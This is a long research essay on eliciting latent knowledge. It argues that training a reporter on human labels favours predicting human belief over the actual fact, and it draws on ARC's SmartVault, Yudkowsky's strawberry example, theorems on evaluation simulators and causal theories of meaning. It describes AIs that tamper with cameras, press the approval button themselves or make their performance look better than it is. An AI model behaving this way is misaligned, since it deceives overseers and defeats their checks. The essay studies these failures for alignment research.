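# Why tracing the causes of human labels tends to select what humans believe instead of the fact

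## The vault, the reporter and the chain of causes behind a label

Eliciting latent knowledge is a problem in AI alignment, the field that studies how to make AI systems do what people intend. A model trained to predict the world may represent facts that its human supervisors cannot observe, and the problem is to get the model to report those facts in answer to ordinary questions. Part of the difficulty is connecting the words in a question to the right parts of the model, such as the word "diamond" when a person asks whether a diamond is still in a room. The obvious way to do this is to use examples that people have labelled. But people label examples according to what they believe, which depends only partly on whether the diamond is there.

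### The SmartVault

In *Eliciting latent knowledge*, a report from the Alignment Research Center (ARC), Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021) imagine a building called the SmartVault, built to keep a diamond safe. Its sensors and its actuators, such as locks and motors, work together in ways too complicated for a person to manage, so an AI operates them. The core of this AI is a predictor, a trained model that takes in footage from a camera in the room and a proposed sequence of actions, and forecasts what the camera will show afterwards. A search procedure runs through many action sequences. People, or a model that imitates their judgments, evaluate the forecast footage, and the vault carries out a sequence whose footage looks good.

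The weak point is the phrase "looks good". One sequence of actions might swap the diamond for a fake, and another might interfere with the camera, but in both cases the forecast video shows a diamond on its pedestal. To forecast the later frames correctly, the predictor has to account for the interference somewhere in its computation. Christiano and colleagues conclude that the predictor already contains, in some form, the information people need. Extra cameras would help for a while, but the researchers want a method that still works when a plan can defeat every camera.

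They start with a reporter, a component that reads the predictor's internal state and answers questions such as "Is the diamond still on the pedestal?" Training the reporter requires examples with correct answers, which people can supply only when they can tell what happened. So a weak AI operates the vault during training. Its plans are simple, any tampering it attempts is crude enough for a person to spot, and people label the results. They hope a reporter trained on these easy cases will still give true answers in hard ones.

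Whether it does depends on which method of answering it has learned. A direct translator answers with what the predictor represents as true. In ARC's example, the predictor keeps track of what is at every point in space, while a person thinks in terms of a few places, such as "inside the SmartVault" or "inside a robber's pack". The direct translator finds the points where the predictor has a diamond, checks which of the person's places they fall in, and answers accordingly. A human simulator takes only the footage and the actions from the predictor, works out what a person would conclude from them, and gives that conclusion as its answer. ARC's later post *Prizes for ELK proposals* describes the human simulator as a map that translates the observations correctly and then fills in everything behind them as a human would.

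Suppose a thief takes the diamond in full view of the camera. Both reporters answer "no" when asked whether the diamond is there. Now suppose the thief puts a screen in front of the lens, showing a picture of the undisturbed room, before taking the diamond. The direct translator still answers "no", but the human simulator answers "yes". This is a tampering case, because the picture and the human's belief don't match the fact. The training set contains no tampering that a person would miss, so the two reporters get identical scores on it as long as the labellers make no mistakes.

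*Clarifying what ELK is trying to achieve* argues that the human simulator's fault is that the reporter does its own reasoning, at a human level, when it should be looking at the predictor. The post rejects the idea that the simulator is a flatterer or a liar. *Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (2026) applies the same distinction, in the same two terms, to language models, whose training may favour answers that satisfy an evaluator with limited evidence.

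### The label chain

In a causal graph, each variable is a point, and an arrow from X to Y means that Y depends directly on X. A causal graph that also includes each variable's probability given its direct causes is a Bayes net, and it determines the probability of every possible combination of values. Bayes nets need not be causal in general, but the arrows here represent causation. Christiano and colleagues assume that the predictor and the human both reason with Bayes nets, though not the same one. They grant that a real neural network will be messier, but argue that a training method should at least work in the tidy case.

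For a label in the vault, a small graph is enough:

F → S → B → L

F is whether the diamond is there, S is the camera picture, B is whether the human believes the diamond is there, and L is the label the human gives. Light from the pedestal produces the picture, the picture produces a belief, and the belief produces an answer. "Upstream" means nearer to F, and "downstream" means nearer to L. Tampering, T, is a second cause of the picture, so an arrow also runs from T to S. In symbols:

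P(F, T, S, B, L) = P(F, T) · P(S | F, T) · P(B | S) · P(L | B)

The diamond and the tampering share the term P(F, T) because they are not independent; people who cover cameras tend to steal things. Each remaining factor gives the probability of one variable given its direct causes. The diamond affects the label only through the picture. When a screen covers the lens, T determines S regardless of F, and B and L follow from S as usual.

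The graph omits the action sequence, which the labeller in ARC's setup sees along with the video. This matters little when the actions are too complicated to follow. The variable T can stand for any interference that breaks the ordinary connection between the room and what the person sees. Besides a screen over the lens, Christiano and colleagues mention photodetectors that fail and a data feed that no longer comes from the camera. F is meant to be a plain fact, and quickly swapping the diamond for a fake clearly makes it false. ARC sets aside borderline cases, such as replacing the diamond's atoms one by one with new carbon atoms over many years.

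On this graph, the two reporters differ only in which variable they report. The direct translator reports the value of F, as the predictor represents it, and the human simulator reports the value of B.

### Words whose users are mistaken

Kripke's *Naming and Necessity* argues that a word can refer to something its users understand badly. It rejects the view that a name refers to whatever fits the description in the speaker's head. Someone who knows only that Richard Feynman is a famous physicist, and who can't easily distinguish him from Murray Gell-Mann, can still refer to Feynman by using his name. Feynman's parents named him, other people picked up the name from them, and a chain of speakers leads from the present user back to him. The actual chain determines whom the name refers to, even if the speaker misremembers it. *Naming and Necessity* treats "gold" similarly. The word refers to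 the kind that almost all the items in some original sample belong to. A few pieces of fool's gold in the sample would still not be gold, and gold's yellowness could even turn out to be an optical illusion.

Putnam (1975), in *The meaning of 'meaning'*, made the point by imagining a planet, Twin Earth, where the lakes hold a liquid that looks and tastes like water but has a different chemical formula, XYZ. In 1750 nobody on either planet could have told the two liquids apart, and a speaker on Earth might have had a double on Twin Earth with exactly the same thoughts. Putnam held that "water" nevertheless referred to H2O when the speaker on Earth used it and to XYZ when the double did. Each speaker's word covers whatever is the same liquid as the local samples, and it may take a great deal of chemistry to find out what that is. This view, externalism, has become popular, though the philosopher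 Sarah Sawyer overstates its success somewhat when she remarks in the New Statesman (2025), "We're all externalists now." As Raatikainen points out in *Theories of Reference*, a number of noted philosophers have defended description-based theories of reference by devising subtler descriptions, including some that mention causes.

### From reference to a rule

This is attractive for the vault because, next to a sufficiently capable predictor, the people labelling videos are in something like the position of English speakers in 1750. They have a rough notion of a diamond as a hard, clear, sparkling stone, while the predictor may represent carbon lattices, fields, or structures for which no human word exists. Searching the predictor for something that matches the human description would be a poor way to find the diamond, because a good fake also fits that description and people may not recognise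 the predictor's representation of the real stone.

Christiano and colleagues admit that they cannot precisely specify the functions a direct translator should apply. Informally, they picture it translating from the predictor's model to reality and from reality to the human's model, and they suggest that a better philosophical understanding of that relationship might be one way to approach the problem. A causal theory of reference seems to offer such an understanding. Michael Devitt's *Reference*, in the Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy (1998), stresses that under causal theories speakers need not know what fixes the reference of their own words. The labellers would not have to define "diamond" in the language of physics. It would be enough that they had dealings with diamonds and that the predictor's model included those dealings.

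The Alignment Research Center itself later moved in a related direction. *Finding gliders in the game of life* describes searching for the "reason" behind particular correlations in a model's output, as a way to point to structure inside the model. The game of life is a grid whose cells switch on and off by fixed rules, and gliders are small patterns that travel across it. According to the post, the same approach would identify "strawberry" within a model of quantum field theory.

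Causal-explanatory reference-fixing is a rule that takes a word, the predictor's causal model, and a record of cases in which people applied the word or withheld it. Under this rule, the word refers to whichever variable in the model, or function of several variables, best explains how people applied it. A reporter built on the rule uses the labelled cases to find that variable or function, then answers each new question by reading off its value.

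This rule differs somewhat from Kripke's proposal. He assumed that a speaker who picks up a name intends to use it for the same thing as the person they learned it from, and he warned that not every causal chain determines what a name refers to. For example, a chain may run from "Santa Claus" back to a historical saint, but children who use the name are probably not talking about the saint. The rule relies on the words "best explains" to replace all such conditions. This is hard because the diamond's presence helps to explain why a labeller said "yes", but so do the picture and the labeller's belief. Philosophers of mind call the general difficulty the distality problem, which is to explain why a thought or word is about a distant cause and not a nearer one on the same chain.

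### The strawberry on the pedestal

The worry that labels might lead to the wrong link in the causal chain is older than the SmartVault. Arbital's *Identifying causal goal concepts from sensory data* describes a simpler version, in which a teacher shows an AI strawberries through a webcam. The AI receives a pattern of pixels, but the teacher means the thing that caused the pixels. An AI that learned the pixel pattern instead could achieve its goal by putting a photograph of strawberries in front of the webcam. In the vault's terms, it would have learned S in place of F.

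Yudkowsky, in *Look where I'm pointing, not at my finger*, a page last edited in September 2016, added the people who do the labelling. The task is to get a strawberry onto a pedestal in front of the webcam. One person, User1, chooses objects and places them there. Another, User2, watches and presses a button on seeing what looks like a strawberry on the pedestal. The chain behind each press is a long one:

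strawberry farm → strawberry → User1 takes it to the pedestal → strawberry on the pedestal → User2 sees it → User2 classifies it → User2 presses the button

The intended target is the strawberry on the pedestal, and User2's judgment and hand are only meant to indicate it. After training, the AI can produce its own objects. Yudkowsky considers a plastic strawberry good enough to fool User2, and a small robot that sprouts legs, runs to the button and presses it. Both get a positive label, though neither is a strawberry. Adding a User3 who can override the button doesn't help, since the AI could model and manipulate User3 as well.

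Yudkowsky's chain closely matches the label chain. The strawberry on the pedestal is F, User2's classification is B and the button press is L. User2 looks at the scene directly, so what User2 sees takes the place of the camera picture. But Yudkowsky's chain has extra links at the start. "Things that come from strawberry farms" would also sort the training cases well, so a rule that looks for causes could go too far upstream as well as stop short. In the robot example, the concern is the other end of the chain, where the button press, which is downstream even of belief, is also a candidate.

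Yudkowsky expected the AI to err toward later links in the chain, because those should fit the labels better for any AI able to model them. He also thought an AI might understand strawberries during development and User2's psychology only later, in which case it would start selecting the wrong concept after the tests were over. Still, he did not think the problem was hopeless for machine learning.

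Christiano and colleagues call Yudkowsky's case "essentially the same counterexample" as their human simulator, but they differ from him over what to work on first. As they read him, he is mostly concerned with mistakes in the labels and with the human overseer being part of the AI's own model of the world. They put more weight on the possibility that training will settle on the human simulator even when every label is correct, because a model of how humans reason may be simpler than a translation from a huge and alien predictor.

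Suppose a predictor represents every link from F to L, and causal-explanatory reference-fixing selects the one that best explains what the labellers said. If it selects F, the result is the direct translator, which answers "no" in the case of the thief behind the screen. If it selects B, the result is the human simulator, which answers "yes".

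## Why the belief variable predicts labels best

On the label chain, the human's belief always predicts the label at least as well as the diamond does. It predicts better if a fake picture fools even one labeller in the training set. Both results follow from the shape of the graph, whatever its particular probabilities. The proof is short and uses standard quantities from information theory.

### Measuring a prediction

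Suppose a forecaster states a probability for each label before seeing it. Log-loss, a common way to score such forecasts, is −log₂ p bits, where p is the probability the forecaster gave to the label that turns up. The loss is 1 bit when p is 50%, about 0.014 bits when p is 99%, and about 6.6 bits when p is 1%, so log-loss heavily penalizes confident mistakes. Over many labels, the forecaster minimizes the loss by stating the true probabilities.

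The entropy of the label, H(L), is the lowest average cost for a forecaster who knows how often people answer "yes" overall and nothing else. If the forecaster also learns the value of some variable X before each forecast, the lowest average cost is the conditional entropy, H(L | X). The saving is the mutual information between the label and X:

I(L; X) = H(L) − H(L | X)

The saving is never negative, because a forecaster can always ignore X. If the forecaster already knows another variable, Z, the additional saving from X is the conditional mutual information, I(L; X | Z), which is never negative either.

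### From screening off to the inequality

On the graph F → S → B → L, the label depends directly on belief alone. Once a forecaster knows that the labeller believes the diamond is there, learning whether it really is there doesn't change the forecast. So B screens off F from L, or in symbols, I(L; F | B) = 0. In the case of the thief with the screen, the labeller believes the diamond is safe and so answers "yes", and the empty pedestal doesn't make that answer any less likely.

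Now suppose the forecaster learns both variables. The total saving is the same in whichever order they arrive:

I(L; B) + I(L; F | B) = I(L; F) + I(L; B | F)

The second term on the left is zero, which leaves:

I(L; B) = I(L; F) + I(L; B | F)

Since the last term can't be negative, I(L; B) is at least as large as I(L; F). This is the data-processing inequality. Textbooks usually state it from the other end of the chain, with a signal losing information about its source at each step. Mutual information is symmetric, so the result holds from either end.

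Rewriting the equation in terms of costs gives the size of the gap:

H(L | F) − H(L | B) = I(L; B | F)

The diamond's disadvantage as a predictor, in bits per label, is the extra information about the label that the belief would give someone who already knew the fact. A better camera or a more careful labeller can shrink this disadvantage, but nothing can make it negative, so on average labels from this chain favour either the belief or neither.

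### The vault in numbers

Suppose the diamond is present in 90% of the training cases, and the labeller always recognises it. When the diamond is absent, a fake picture fools the labeller 20% of the time. The labeller also accidentally records the opposite of what they believe on 1% of labels, at random.

| Diamond | Labeller's belief | Share of cases | Chance of a "yes" label |
|---|---|---|---|
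| Present | It is there | 90% | 99% |
| Absent | It is there | 2% | 99% |
| Absent | It is gone | 8% | 1% |

A forecaster who knows the belief assigns 99% probability to the matching answer. The average log loss is 0.99 × 0.0145 + 0.01 × 6.644, or about 0.081 bits per label.

A forecaster who knows only the fact does equally well when the diamond is present. When it is absent, the chance of a "yes" is 0.2 × 0.99 + 0.8 × 0.01 = 0.206, which gives an entropy of 0.734 bits per label. The average over both cases is 0.9 × 0.081 + 0.1 × 0.734, or about 0.146 bits.

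The fact is still a good predictor. With neither variable, each label would take 0.431 bits to encode, and knowing the fact removes about two thirds of that. But belief does better by 0.065 bits per label, or about 650 bits over 10,000 labels. This corresponds to odds of more than 10¹⁹⁵ to 1 in favour of belief.

If the training set contains no fakes, belief and fact agree in every case. Predicting from either gives an average loss of 0.081 bits per label, so even ten billion labels would not separate them. But a single fake labelled "yes" is enough to break the tie. A forecaster who relies on the fact gave "yes" a 1% chance and loses 6.6 bits on that label, while one who relies on belief loses only 0.014 bits, so the label favours belief by 99 to 1.

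The inequality applies to the labeller's actual belief, which a real predictor has to estimate. If the estimate were wrong at random in 2% of cases, the predictor's loss would be 0.152 bits per label, slightly more than if it used the fact. With errors in 1% of cases, the loss would be 0.124 bits, less than with the fact. This gives some support to Yudkowsky's worry that an AI might understand strawberries early and its teacher's psychology only later. A modest improvement in the AI's model of the teacher could change which concept fits best, even if the labels stayed the same.

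John Wentworth thinks imperfect learning of this kind might help. In his *Alignment By Default*, a learner trains on very noisy data about what people want and has access to another model that already contains a simple representation of human values. Wentworth hopes the learner will use that representation and never work out how people produced the data. He doubts that the right amount of noise exists, and gives the approach a 10–20% chance if the simple representation exists. The vault example suggests that it would take a lot of noise. If fingers slipped on 40% of labels, belief would lead by only about 19 bits over 10,000 labels, but those labels would carry only about 67 bits of information about the diamond. With a million labels at the same slip rate, belief would lead by nearly 1,900 bits.

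### Past belief to the button

The same argument extends past belief to causes even closer to the label. Yudkowsky imagines that User2, who labels strawberries, slips on a banana peel and accidentally presses the button, labelling a scarf as a strawberry. Neither strawberries nor User2's psychology can explain that label, but "whatever makes the button be pressed" explains both it and all the ordinary cases in which a strawberry led User2 to press the button.

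The same algebra applies one link further along the causal chain, where the button press screens off belief from the label. In the vault, a forecaster who knew which button was pressed could predict the label with certainty, saving the 0.081 bits per label that remain when the forecaster knows only the belief. Over 10,000 labels that is about 810 bits, which is more than the forecaster saves by using belief instead of the diamond.

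A predictor can avoid the errors that slips cause only if it can foresee the slips. When slips are truly random, its best forecast of the button press comes from the belief, and those errors remain. But a good predictor might represent some causes of slips, such as a banana peel on the control room floor. Experiments wouldn't necessarily favor the belief over the press either, since an AI that pressed the button itself would see the label appear.

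The argument ultimately leads to the label itself, since nothing predicts the label better. If "best explains" in causal-explanatory reference-fixing means "best predicts", then "diamond" refers to whatever gets the label "diamond", and no labeller can ever be wrong. That would be an odd result for a rule inspired by Kripke, who held that a piece of fool's gold in the original sample was still not gold.

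So "best explains" has to mean something more than "best predicts". This is reasonable in ordinary life, where a doctor explains a patient's complaint by the infection even though the patient's belief that something is wrong predicts the complaint better. But anyone who wants to build a reporter on the rule has to specify the additional criterion, and it has to select the diamond rather than an earlier cause, such as the mine it came from.

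Removing belief from the list of candidates would not be enough, because the rule also allows functions of several variables. One such function, "the diamond is there, or a convincing fake picture is", uses no variable downstream of the picture. In the vault example it matches the labeller's belief in every case, so it predicts the labels equally well, at 0.081 bits. Yudkowsky describes the same danger for strawberries. If the AI may use sufficiently complicated properties of the object on the pedestal, those properties could amount to a hidden model of how User2 reacts to it.

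A better predictor does not solve the problem either. A molecule-by-molecule simulation of a forest could predict everything the trees do without marking which molecules make up a tree. Wentworth uses this example to argue that predictive power alone cannot define a concept such as "tree" or "human values". Someone still has to specify where in the model the concept is.

### Which mistakes matter

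Random slips reduce both forecasters' accuracy equally, so they don't favour belief over fact, but fakes do. Yudkowsky relies on this difference in point 20 of *AGI Ruin*, where he argues that because human raters' errors are regular and predictable, the best predictive explanation of their answers is a psychological one that reproduces the errors.

Whether label errors are harmful also depends on how the learner is scored and what information it has. Menon, van Rooyen and Natarajan (2016) proved in *Learning from Binary Labels with Instance-Dependent Corruption* that if the probability of a label being flipped varies from case to case but is always below one half, the best yes-or-no guess is the same for the corrupted labels as for the clean ones.

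In the vault example, a learner might see only whether the diamond is present. When the diamond is absent, 20.6% of the labels are wrong, so the learner's best single guess at the label is still "no", the true answer, although log-loss penalises it for the fakes. If the learner also sees the tampering, its best guess becomes "yes" in the cases with a convincing fake, where 99% of the labels are wrong. The labels have not changed, but the learner now has enough information to predict the mistakes, as any predictor good enough to be worth questioning probably would.

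Even when fewer than half the labels flip, the reassurance applies only to judging whether something is more likely than not. Suppose the vault's owner wants to act only when the diamond is at least 90% likely to be there, and 20% of labels flip. When the true probability is 90%, only 74% of labels are "yes", and the owner has to know the flip rate to convert between the two figures. Menon and colleagues prove that the flip rate is needed for every threshold except one half.

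Learning from noisy labels is harder without some such assumption about the errors. In *Binary Classification with Instance and Label Dependent Label Noise*, Im and Grigas (2023) derived a worst-case limit on such learning, a constant proportional to the average noise rate. They conclude that learning from noisy labels is impossible without clean examples or strong assumptions about the data.

### Two theorems about honest answers

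*The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (Friedl, Ward and colleagues, 2026) proves theorems about trained agents that formalize the difference between fact and belief. It uses causal influence diagrams, which are causal graphs with two extra kinds of variable, a decision for the agent and a utility that represents the training objective. Arrows into the decision show what the agent can observe. In the running example, an agent reads weather reports and answers questions about the weather. Sunshine affects the measurements in the reports, but the developers don't observe it, so no arrow can run directly from the sunshine to the agent's reward.

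An agent is robustly capable if it acts optimally under every change to the probabilities in the diagram. Suppose an agent's reward depends on the actual wind, and its wind gauge jams at "no wind". If the agent is robustly capable and learns of the fault, it stops repeating the reading and infers the wind from its other information. An agent is honest if it reports the answer it considers most probable, and truthful if it reports the correct answer. Friedl and colleagues prove that honesty and truthfulness coincide for sufficiently capable agents with enough information, so rewarding true answers seems like a promising way to get honest ones.

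But someone or something has to judge which answers are true, so the diagram includes an evaluator, E, which makes a best guess at the correct answer from limited information. The agent gets a reward of 1 if its answer matches E's guess and 0 otherwise. An agent that always gives E's guess is called an evaluation simulator. This is a broader name for the human simulator, since the evaluator need not be a person. E corresponds to B on the label chain. In one of the paper's examples, an agent learns to judge computer code from an engineer's verdicts. An evaluation simulator would differ from an honest agent only on code whose flaws are too subtle for the engineer to find.

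Theorem 5.1 shows that every robustly capable agent is dishonest if the evaluator makes "learnable mistakes" during training. A mistake is learnable if, given everything the agent observes, the evaluator's most probable verdict differs from the most probable truth. A robustly capable agent does whatever earns the most, and matching the evaluator earns the most, so it gives the evaluator's verdict. But an earlier theorem by Richens and Everitt implies that such an agent has an accurate causal model of its environment. Its own best guess is therefore the truth, and it is giving an answer it doesn't believe.

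In the vault, the fakes are learnable mistakes if the reporter can detect the tampering in the predictor's state, but the random slips are not.

In Theorem 5.2 the evaluator makes no mistakes in training, but makes some in a situation that training doesn't cover. Friedl and colleagues compare two goals, giving the most probable truth and matching the evaluator. Within training the same behaviour is optimal for both, as in the vault example once the fakes are gone. An agent that pursues the second goal everywhere has a flawless training record, so a training strategy that is indifferent between capable agents may well produce it. When the evaluator later makes a mistake, the agent repeats it.

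### What the theorems assume

Theorem 5.2 is weaker than the paper's title suggests. It shows that training may produce an evaluation simulator but doesn't estimate how likely this is, and it relies mostly on the assumption of indifference. The abstract makes the stronger claim that no feedback-based strategy that depends only on the agent's behaviour can guarantee an honest agent. But a strategy can score only behaviour without being indifferent. Gradient descent, the standard method of adjusting a neural network step by step, might find one of two equally successful agents far more often than the other, perhaps because that agent is simpler.

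Theorem 5.1 is the stronger result because it doesn't need indifference. It does need agents that are actually optimal, and its proof concerns training distributions in which the evaluator makes learnable mistakes. If an agent is optimal only on those distributions, the theorem doesn't determine how it answers elsewhere. The theorem also inherits conditions from Richens and Everitt's work: it holds for "almost all" diagrams, the best behaviour must change when the environment changes, and the agent's answer must not affect anything else that determines its reward. This last condition rules out answers that manipulate the evaluator, as well as the robot that runs over and presses the button, so the theorem covers the step from fact to belief but not the step from belief to button.

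For the question of what "diamond" refers to, the most important assumption is that the agent's model contains the same variables as the real environment and that each question names exactly one of them. Friedl and colleagues thus treat the problem of reference as solved. Even under this assumption, the feedback rewards answers that match the evaluator's verdict. A perfect rule for finding the diamond in the predictor would therefore not be enough if developers then trained the reporter to match human answers. Developers would have to use the rule to read off the answer directly. The theorems do not establish whether such a rule exists, and Friedl and colleagues list reference among the problems for future work.

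Another approach is to use knowledge of how the evaluator goes wrong. In *When Your AIs Deceive You*, Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024) analysed training in which people judge an AI's behaviour but see only part of it. They proved conditions under which this training is guaranteed to produce an AI that makes its performance look better than it is, goes out of its way to make an impression, or both. They also showed that if developers know what people can't see and allow for it, the feedback in some cases reveals what people value, up to an additive constant. In other realistic cases, no amount of feedback can remove the ambiguity about what they value.

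Lang and Forré (2025), in *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight*, develop this idea with a simulated robot hand that was supposed to grasp a ball. The hand sometimes just hovered between the ball and the camera, and people who thought it had grasped the ball gave it good marks. Someone who knows what these people believed can attribute those marks to grasping, and then reward real grasps. Lang and Forré model a person's feedback as a sum over features, each weighted by how strongly the person believes it is present. Replacing the believed features with the actual ones gives the value of what happened.

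This works only if people's beliefs vary enough. Suppose the labellers always believe that the diamond is safe exactly when they believe that the door is locked. Their feedback then shows how much they value the two together, but not each separately. The ambiguity matters if the diamond can vanish from behind a locked door. Lang and Forré prove that the ambiguity disappears when the beliefs cover, in a linear sense, all the combinations of features that can really occur.

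The method is a good way to use mistaken feedback to learn what people want, but it is less helpful for finding the diamond. To replace believed features with actual ones, the AI must know which features are actually present, including whether the diamond is there. Lang and Forré relax the demand for an exact model of the person and suggest building a sufficiently rich one from large general-purpose AI models, but they have not yet tested this.

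### Can careful labelling close the gap?

Christiano and colleagues accept that any systematic error lets the human simulator score better than the direct translator, but they see several promising ways to avoid or tolerate errors.

One possible fix is to relax the loss. Instead of training the reporter to imitate human answers exactly, developers would compare its answer with an alternative and penalise it only if a person judged it unambiguously worse. A human simulator would then gain nothing by copying arbitrary habits, such as a preference for one of two acceptable answers, but it would still benefit from fakes. A labeller fooled by a good fake is confident that the diamond is there, and will penalise an honest "no".

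For such cases, Christiano and colleagues suggest training an AI critic to point out how the labeller might be mistaken. The labeller could often be unsure and give no judgment, as long as enough confident and correct judgments remained. They think the critic's task should be fairly easy for an AI that can predict both the truth and what people will conclude. This is probably the most useful of their suggestions, because it deals with the fakes directly. But it relies on the critic to raise the relevant doubts, which is close to the honesty that the reporter is supposed to provide. They also concede that a sufficiently sophisticated AI might make a person doubt anything, and hope to guard against this by building up from AI systems that are already trustworthy.

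Developers could also look for the few labels responsible for a bad result. If they held out some situations in which they know the two reporters would disagree, they could estimate how much each training label affects the reporter's answers there, then recheck or discard the most influential labels. This suits a training set with a handful of errors in a billion labels. But the vault example has about 200 fakes among 10,000 labels, and these are more a pattern than outliers.

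The number of label errors training can tolerate depends on what else favours reporting the truth. Christiano and colleagues point out that if training already favoured the direct translator when the labels were perfect, it would tolerate some small amount of error, and a reporter that needed only 10,000 examples could cope with any error rate well below one in 10,000. In the vault example, each undetected fake favours belief by about 6.6 bits, so ten of them would cancel a head start of about 66 bits for the direct translator. With no head start, the direct translator and the human simulator tie on flawless labels, and the first undetected fake breaks the tie in favour of the human simulator.

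## The same problem in causal theories of meaning

Causal-explanatory reference-fixing needs an account of explanation that leads from a label back to the diamond and stops there. Philosophers of mind have looked for something similar, because many of them hope to explain what a thought is about by describing what causes it. They also ran into the distality problem, which Roche and Sober's *Disjunction and Distality* traces back at least to David Armstrong's *A Materialist Theory of the Mind* (1968).

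### Cows, retinas and horses in the dark

The simplest causal theory, which the philosopher Jerry Fodor called the crude causal theory, holds that a type of thought is about whatever reliably causes it. Cows reliably cause the thought COW (the capitals mark a thought), so COW is about cows. But light from a cow first forms a cow-shaped pattern on the retina, and that pattern reliably causes the thought too. Why, then, isn't COW about retinal patterns? The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Theories of Mental Content* raises the same question about hearing a dog, where the causal chain includes a vibrating eardrum and a small bone in the middle ear.

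Garson remarks in *Do Constancy Mechanisms Save Distal Content?* that nobody accepts the crude causal theory. More refined theories face the same question. According to one of them, a brain state is about whatever the mechanism behind it has the biological function of responding to. Certain cells in a toad's midbrain respond to worms, and the mechanism behind them has the function of producing that response. But the mechanism also has the function of making the cells respond to worm-shaped patterns on the toad's retina, because it detects worms through those patterns.

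In the vault example, the label corresponds to the thought and the camera picture to the retinal pattern. The labeller's own belief is an additional candidate, with no counterpart in the cow example.

The distality problem is easy to confuse with the disjunction problem. A horse may cause the thought COW on a dark night, so the crude causal theory seems to imply that COW means "cow or horse-on-a-dark-night", and that someone who took a horse for a cow would not be mistaken. Roche and Sober separate the two problems by time. In the disjunction problem, "cow" and "cow or horse" describe the same moment, and the first logically entails the second. In the distality problem, the candidates are the cow and the retinal pattern it later causes.

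Better viewing conditions can rule out horses as the meaning of COW, but not the retinal pattern. In a floodlit field, horses might stop causing COW, but every cow would still cause it through a pattern on the retina. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy makes this point about theories that count only the causes that operate in normal conditions. For the same reason, even flawless labels in the vault example fit the diamond, the picture and the belief equally well.

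An obvious remedy is to prefer distant causes to near ones. In a version by the philosopher Karen Neander, which Garson describes, a worm-shaped pattern on a toad's retina carries information about a worm, but the worm carries none about the pattern, so the toad's brain state is about the worm. Peter Schulte objected with an imaginary case in which insects turn red when they eat potassium, and toads that need potassium evolve to snap at the red ones. Redness carries information about potassium, so Neander's rule implies that the toad's perception is about potassium, which nobody would say a toad sees.

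Garson thinks the insects raise the separate question of which property of an object the toad detects. But when applied to the causes of a human label, the remedy goes back too far, past the fact itself. The diamond's presence carries information about the delivery that brought it to the vault, just as Yudkowsky's strawberries carry information about the farm.

### Theories built from probabilities alone

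Roche and Sober investigated how much a causal theory of meaning can explain using only a list of a thought's possible causes and the probabilities that connect those causes with the thought. On one such theory, a thought is about the cause that makes it most probable. On another, a thought is about the cause whose probability the thought raises the most. They examined eight basic theories, two of which are equivalent, and 240 hybrids that join the basic ones with "and" or "or".

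To pass the distality test, a theory has to pick the middle of three causes in a chain. Each cause raises the probability of everything after it and screens off everything before it from what follows. The test is lenient, because a theory passes if it picks the right cause under even one assignment of probabilities, however unrealistic. Failing it is therefore a serious problem for a theory, even though passing it is little evidence that the theory is right.

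Most of the theories fail, and the vault example shows why. Overall, 8.8% of the labels are "no". When the labeller believes the diamond is gone, the figure is 99%, an increase of 90 percentage points. When the diamond really is gone, it is only 79%, an increase of 71 points. A formula that Roche and Sober use in their proof connects the two increases:

P(no | gone) − P(no) = r × [P(no | believed gone) − P(no)]

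where r = [P(believed gone | gone) − P(believed gone)] / [1 − P(believed gone)]

The ratio r measures how far learning the fact moves a forecaster towards certainty about the belief. The diamond's absence raises the probability that the labeller believes it gone from 8% to 80%. That is 72 of the 92 points between 8% and certainty, so r is 0.78. Multiplying 0.78 by 90 gives about 71. Whenever the fact leaves some doubt about the belief, r is less than one, and tracing causes selects the belief instead of the fact.

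One basic theory, which says that a thought is about whatever is most probable once the thought has occurred, passes the distality test. In the vault example, it selects the fact when the label is "no", because the diamond is absent in 89.8% of those cases and the labeller believes it absent in 89.6%. The fact is more probable here only because some absences go unnoticed. When the label is "yes", the theory selects the belief, because the labeller believes the diamond is present in 99.9% of those cases and it is present in 97.7%. The theory also fails the disjunction test under every assignment of probabilities, because "the diamond is gone or the lights are off" is always at least as probable as "the diamond is gone".

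Roche and Sober call passing both tests the hard problem, and none of the basic theories or hybrids solves it. Replacing probability with correlation or mutual information doesn't help. Mutual information fails because of the same data-processing inequality that favours belief over the fact in the vault example.

They did find one measure that passes both tests. It takes the square of a cause's probability given the thought, subtracts the square of its probability beforehand, and selects the cause with the largest result. They don't find it plausible, since nothing justifies squaring the probabilities instead of cubing them. It also fails a stricter disjunction test, in which each of the two alternatives makes the thought more probable. The stricter test applies to the vault, because diamonds and convincing fakes both make a "yes" more probable.

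### What explains a label

A falling barometer predicts a storm but doesn't explain it, because barometers don't cause storms. This difference between prediction and explanation doesn't help in the vault case, because the labeller's belief does cause the label. The rule needs a reason to prefer one cause to another, and philosophers of science have proposed several.

James Woodward's *Making Things Happen* (2003) connects explanation with intervention. Roughly, one variable helps explain another if changing the first, without affecting the second by any other route, would change the second. In an ordinary case, with the diamond in place and the camera working, removing the diamond would change the label from "yes" to "no". Changing the picture or the belief would also change the label, so all three help explain it. In the case of the thief behind the screen, putting the diamond back would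 not change the label, because the labeller would still see the screen and answer "yes". Taking down the screen, changing the picture or changing the belief would change it.

Averaged over all cases, the label depends more strongly on the diamond under intervention than it appears to in observational data. In the vault example, the label is "yes" in 99% of cases with the diamond and 20.6% of cases without it, a gap of 78 points. The corresponding gap for belief is 98 points. Much of the difference arises because the people who steal diamonds also put up fakes. If someone instead removed diamonds at random and the overall rate of fakes stayed at 2%, only about 3% of labels would be "yes" when the diamond was absent, and the gap would widen to 96 points. The diamond's effect can't exceed the belief's, because it passes entirely through the belief. It is 0.98 × 0.98, with one factor for the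 step from diamond to belief and one for the step from belief to label.

In later work, Woodward also values stability, which a causal relationship has if it continues to hold when background conditions change. Stability further favors selecting the belief over the diamond, because a screen over the lens breaks the connection between diamond and label but not the one between belief and label.

Stephen Yablo's *Mental Causation* (1992) proposes that a cause should be proportional to its effect, with enough detail to produce it and no more. Yablo imagines a pigeon, Sophie, who has learned to peck at anything red and pecks at a scarlet triangle. The triangle's redness is a better candidate for the cause than its scarlet shade, because Sophie would have pecked at any other shade of red. In the vault, proportionality favours "there is a diamond on the pedestal" over the exact positions of the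 diamond's atoms, and "the picture shows a diamond" over the exact value of every pixel.

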